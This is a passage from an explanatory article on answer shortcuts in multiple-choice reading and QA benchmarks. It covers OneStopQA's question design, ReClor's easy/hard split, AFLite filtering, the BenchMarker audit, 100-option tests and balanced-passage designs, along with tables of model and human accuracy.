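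| Role of the option | Option in this question |
|---|---|
| Right answer, usually not copied word for word | To regulate international drugs policy |
| Misreading of the critical span | To discuss whether indigenous Bolivians may chew coca |
| Taken from another part of the paragraph | To discuss the legal status of Bolivia's constitution |
| Plausible, but with no support in the paragraph | To negotiate extradition agreements for drug traffickers |

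The last option is meant to attract people who guess from general knowledge. But under this plan, the right answer can still be the most sensible one. In this example, a reader might well guess that a drugs convention regulates drugs policy.

Other rules cover the options as a set. Writers should preferably word all four options alike or all four differently. Where one option stands out, it should be the right answer and each kind of wrong answer equally often across questions, so that picking the odd one out gives no advantage. The guidelines also discourage making the misreading the opposite of the right answer and recommend options of similar length. Right answers average 7.2 words, and the three kinds of wrong answer average 7.6, 8.1 and 6.9.

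After a second person had reviewed the questions, Berzak and colleagues tried them out on Prolific. Participants guessed each answer, read the paragraph, and then answered again without looking back. Each question had 32 participants, half with an easier version of the text and half with a harder one. The researchers looked again at any question that met one of these criteria:

| Result in the pilot | Suspected problem |
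|---|---|
| Over 60% chose the right answer before reading | Guessable |
| Under 50% chose it after reading | Faulty question or options |
| Over 95% chose it after reading | Too easy |
| Over 30% chose the same wrong option after reading | Faulty distractor |
| Choice of an option differed by over 30 points between the two texts | Suits only one level of difficulty |

The threshold for guessing is lenient, because a question would pass even if half the participants could guess the answer, twice the 25% expected by chance. The pilot also can't detect cues that only models use, and there was little agreement between RoBERTa and human guessers in which questions they could answer.

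Even so, without the passage, RoBERTa scored lower on OneStopQA (37.2%) than on RACE (47.1%). With the question removed too, it scored 34.7% on OneStopQA and 40.0% on RACE. Including the question added 7.1 points on RACE but only 2.5 on OneStopQA, which suggests that the plan removed most of the clues in how the options fit the question, but fewer of those in the options themselves. However, each run trained RoBERTa on fewer than 300 distinct OneStopQA questions, so training on more might have revealed further clues.

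Unclear questions are also hard to guess, but OneStopQA has too few of them to explain this result. All three judges agreed there was no single right answer for 3.4% of its questions, compared with 18.3% of RACE's. OneStopQA's questions also depend on the intended part of the text. When the researchers deleted just the critical span, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 41.1%, almost as low as with no paragraph at all.

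The main drawback is the labour required. OneStopQA has only 486 questions, and its pilot used 96 participants for each of 30 articles. Collecting 32 responses to each of RACE's 97,687 questions would require more than three million responses.

### ReClor's easy and hard questions

It takes less work to write a test as usual and sort the questions afterwards. Yu and colleagues sorted ReClor's 1,000 test questions by training five models on the answer options alone (GPT, GPT-2 and the smaller versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa), each with four random seeds. They put a question in the "easy" set if all four copies of at least one model answered it correctly. The easy set has 440 questions, and the "hard" set has the other 560.

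The table shows how larger models, which played no part in the sorting, scored on the two sets. Accuracy is in percent.

| Test taker | Input | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Options only | 69.3 | 21.3 |
| BERT-large | Full | 72.0 | 32.3 |
| XLNet-large | Options only | 66.1 | 24.6 |
| XLNet-large | Full | 75.7 | 40.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | Options only | 69.5 | 22.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | Full | 75.5 | 40.0 |
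| Graduate students | Full | 57.1 | 67.2 |

The sorting worked for these models, since none of them beat chance on the hard set when given only the options. But they are larger models related to the ones used for the sorting, and they were trained on the same questions.

The students scored ten points lower on the "easy" questions than on the hard ones. Ten students answered ten questions each, so the difference could be chance, but the "easy" label clearly describes what was easy for models.

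Yu and colleagues required correct answers from all four copies of the model because random guessing would achieve that on only 0.4% of questions. That figure probably understates the role of luck. The copies start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same questions, so they often choose the same option. If they all choose it for some irrelevant reason, they will all be right about a quarter of the time.

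Moving those lucky successes to the easy set leaves the hard set with the questions where the same preference leads to a wrong answer. That may be why BERT-large scored below 25% on the hard set. It also means that a low full-input score there can't be attributed to poor reasoning alone, because a model with similar preferences would be misled more often than usual.

### What a filter guarantees against later models

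A filter removes only the questions that meet its criterion for the models used to build it, so another model may still find cues in the questions that remain. In ReClor, no single model identified more than 245 of the 440 easy questions, so a filter based on any one of them would have missed at least 195 that the others found.

The more the deleted questions overlap with those a later model can answer without the passage, the less that model gains from shortcuts. Suppose a filter deletes 40% of a test's questions, and a later model could answer 60% of the original questions without the passage. If the model was right on all the deleted questions, it will score 33% on the rest. If it was right equally often on the deleted and remaining questions, it will still score 60%.

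Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* that the strength of the filter also matters. They used a method called AFLite to filter four datasets, including COSMOS QA, with each of 18 models in turn. AFLite uses a partly trained model to turn each question into a list of numbers. It then trains many simple classifiers on random samples of these lists, deletes the questions that most classifiers get right, and repeats. Unlike ReClor's sorting, AFLite used the full input, so it also deleted questions that a model could answer by reading.

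Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the original MultiNLI questions, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Weaker filters had evidently left in many questions that better models could answer. But on COSMOS QA, most models stayed well above chance even after the strongest filter.

The filtered tests had other problems. Models built on the same pretrained model as the filter did especially badly, and the ranking of models changed with the filter. The filters also kept a disproportionate number of questions whose answers human annotators disagreed about. On a dataset like RACE, where many questions have no single right answer, filtering could make the test harder by concentrating its faulty questions.

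Filtering can fail badly against a model trained on the answer options. Such a model correctly answered 93% of the questions in GoldenSwag, the filtered version of HellaSwag. Designers need little more than computing time to filter a test (20 training runs for ReClor), though they lose some questions and would have to repeat the filtering as models improve.

### An audit by language models

*BenchMarker*, a toolkit from Balepur and colleagues, checks a test for shortcuts using models that were not trained on it. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet see only the options, reason step by step, choose an answer and guess what the question was. If most of the models choose the right answer, a judge model compares the guessed question with the real one. The toolkit reports a shortcut only if the questions differ in meaning.

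In one example, the options include a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the can because the other options aren't drinks, or by guessing that the question is about recycling. Balepur and colleagues count only the first as a shortcut. GPT-5's judgments of whether there was a shortcut matched those of human annotators on 82% of 271 items. Always answering "no shortcut" would have matched on 64%.

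This exemption suits a science test but not a reading test. A version for reading tests would have to show the models the question, withhold the passage and drop the exemption. It would then be a transferred filter, good at finding shortcuts that models learned from other data but likely to miss quirks that a model learns only by training on the test.

#### The 19 writing rules

Language models also check each question against 19 rules from research on nursing exams. The table groups them by purpose.

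| Purpose | Rules |
|---|---|
| Don't give the answer away | Make every distractor plausible; keep options similar in length and detail; make them all fit the question grammatically; don't repeat the question's words in the right answer; give no logical clues; don't build the right answer from elements that recur in the distractors; avoid absolute terms unless they are accurate; avoid vague terms such as "often" |
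| Be clear | Ask one focused question; state the whole problem before the options; use clear language; leave out unnecessary information; have exactly one best answer |
| Keep the format simple | Put numbers in order; avoid negative questions, gaps to fill, "all of the above", "none of the above" and options that combine other options |

Fewer than half of the rules are mainly about guessing, so a question can break several and still require the passage. Questions in COSMOS QA often break the rule against "none of the above", and those in RACE++ often break the rule against gaps.

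#### How common the flaws are

Balepur and colleagues audited up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of questions that the models answered correctly from the options alone, the percentage still flagged as shortcuts after the comparison of questions, and the percentage with at least two writing flaws, enough for education researchers to consider a question unacceptable.

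| Benchmark | Source | Right from options | Shortcut | Two or more writing flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT (mathematics) | Exams | 38 | 21 | 25 |
| ARC | Exams | 55 | 6 | 43 |
| AQuA | Exams | 22 | 20 | 44 |
| MMLU | Exams | 49 | 9 | 64 |
| SuperGPQA | Experts and models | 27 | 10 | 77 |
| OpenBookQA | Crowd workers | 51 | 21 | 90 |
| PIQA | Crowd workers | 88 | 20 | 92 |
| SocialIQA | Crowd workers | 52 | 23 | 95 |
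| CommonsenseQA | Crowd workers | 14 | 4 | 96 |
| QASC | Crowd workers | 13 | 4 | 97 |
| TruthfulQA | Researchers | 83 | 6 | 97 |
| HellaSwag | Language model | 84 | 14 | 100 |

The figures for questions answered correctly from the options alone include lucky guesses, which are more likely on some benchmarks than others (PIQA, for example, has only two options per question). Exam questions had far fewer writing flaws than questions from the other sources but were not clearly better at preventing shortcuts.

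The figures for writing flaws are probably too high, at least for exams. On a separate set of university exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with human judgments on individual rules 86% of the time. Always reporting no flaw would have agreed 93% of the time. If each of the 19 checks wrongly found a flaw 5% of the time, independently of the others, about a quarter of flawless questions would appear to have two or more flaws.

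#### How flagged questions affect scores

Ten language models then took the tests with the questions visible. The table gives their average accuracy over all the audited questions, in percent.

| Reason for flagging | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Models answered correctly from the options | 84.5 | 69.0 |
| Shortcut | 77 | 77 |
| Two or more writing flaws | 75 | 83 |

Models did much better on questions they could also answer from the options alone, but this does not show that they used a shortcut when they saw the question. Some answers may be common knowledge, which helps with or without the question. The questions flagged for shortcuts were no easier than the rest, and deleting them left the ranking of the ten models unchanged. Deleting questions with two or more writing flaws moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth, a bigger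 change than deleting the same number at random usually produced.

Repairs often caused new flaws. With MMLU-Pro's machine-written options, the share of questions with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one right answer rose from 10% to 22%. In one question, the right answer is "zero" and an option marked wrong is "does not change". When Balepur and colleagues asked three models to correct TruthfulQA's writing flaws, about two-thirds of the questions still had at least two flaws, and more than half had gained a new one.

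An audit costs 2 to 3 cents per question with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 10 to 15 cents with Gemini 2.5 Pro. At those rates, checking the 5,642 test questions in RACE++ would cost about $110 to $850, plus the cost of processing any passages. Someone would still have to rewrite the flawed questions.

### More options

Adding options makes a lucky guess less likely, which weakens shortcuts that rule out wrong answers much more than shortcuts that recognise right ones. A candidate who can only rule out half the options scores 50% with four options, 20% with ten and 2% with 100. A candidate who recognises 39% of the right answers without the passage and guesses the rest scores 54%, 45% and 40%. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, yet a model trained on the options alone scored 41%.

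Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, tested models on lists of 4 to 100 Korean sentences, exactly one of which had a spelling or spacing error. For each of 30 faulty sentences, they drew 1,000 sets of correct sentences at every list length. The table shows percentage accuracy on the harder of two versions.

| Model | 4 options | 100 options |
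|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 98.8 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3 | 71.7 |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 92.6 | 21.2 |
| A.X 4.0 | 89.0 | 56.6 |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 81.2 | 14.0 |

The longer lists revealed large differences between models that had looked similar with four options. They also brought out a different shortcut, favoring sentences early in the list. HyperCLOVA made 71% of its choices from the first 20 sentences, and EXAONE 64%, although the faulty sentence was equally likely to be at any position.

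To check whether long prompts caused the decline, Lee and Son added irrelevant text without changing the options. This made little difference to the Gemini models and A.X, so their main difficulty was choosing among many similar sentences. But HyperCLOVA's accuracy on the easier version varied by 47 points depending on the added text.

The method suits spelling because any correct sentence can serve as a distractor. In a reading test, each distractor must be wrong according to the passage and still tempting, and writing three for each OneStopQA question took careful planning. A hundred options would also be impractical for human test-takers. Even in the spelling task, each model had to answer 30,000 times per list length.

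### Free answers and balanced passages

Removing the options removes their cues. Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching cost no more to run than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider. But more than half of the questions they examined were unsuitable without their options, and the rest leaned towards science and mathematics. They did not test whether a model could gain undeserved credit by giving vague or multiple answers.

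Many reading questions would have the same problem. ReClor often asks which option would most weaken an argument, and without options there could be many good answers. Requiring free-form answers also wouldn't stop people from answering some questions from general knowledge.

Balancing the answers gives a stronger guarantee, as in IBM-Debater, where the passage-free system of Raina and colleagues scored exactly 50%. For a reading test, a writer could pair each question and its four options with four different passages, each making a different option right. A system that cannot see the passage cannot tell the four versions apart, so its expected score is 25%, however much it knows. With only two passages per question, its expected score could be at most 50%.

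This would hold for later models too, but it requires up to four times as many passages, and some questions would have to be dropped. For example, it is hard to write a truthful passage in which Google is mainly used for something other than searching.
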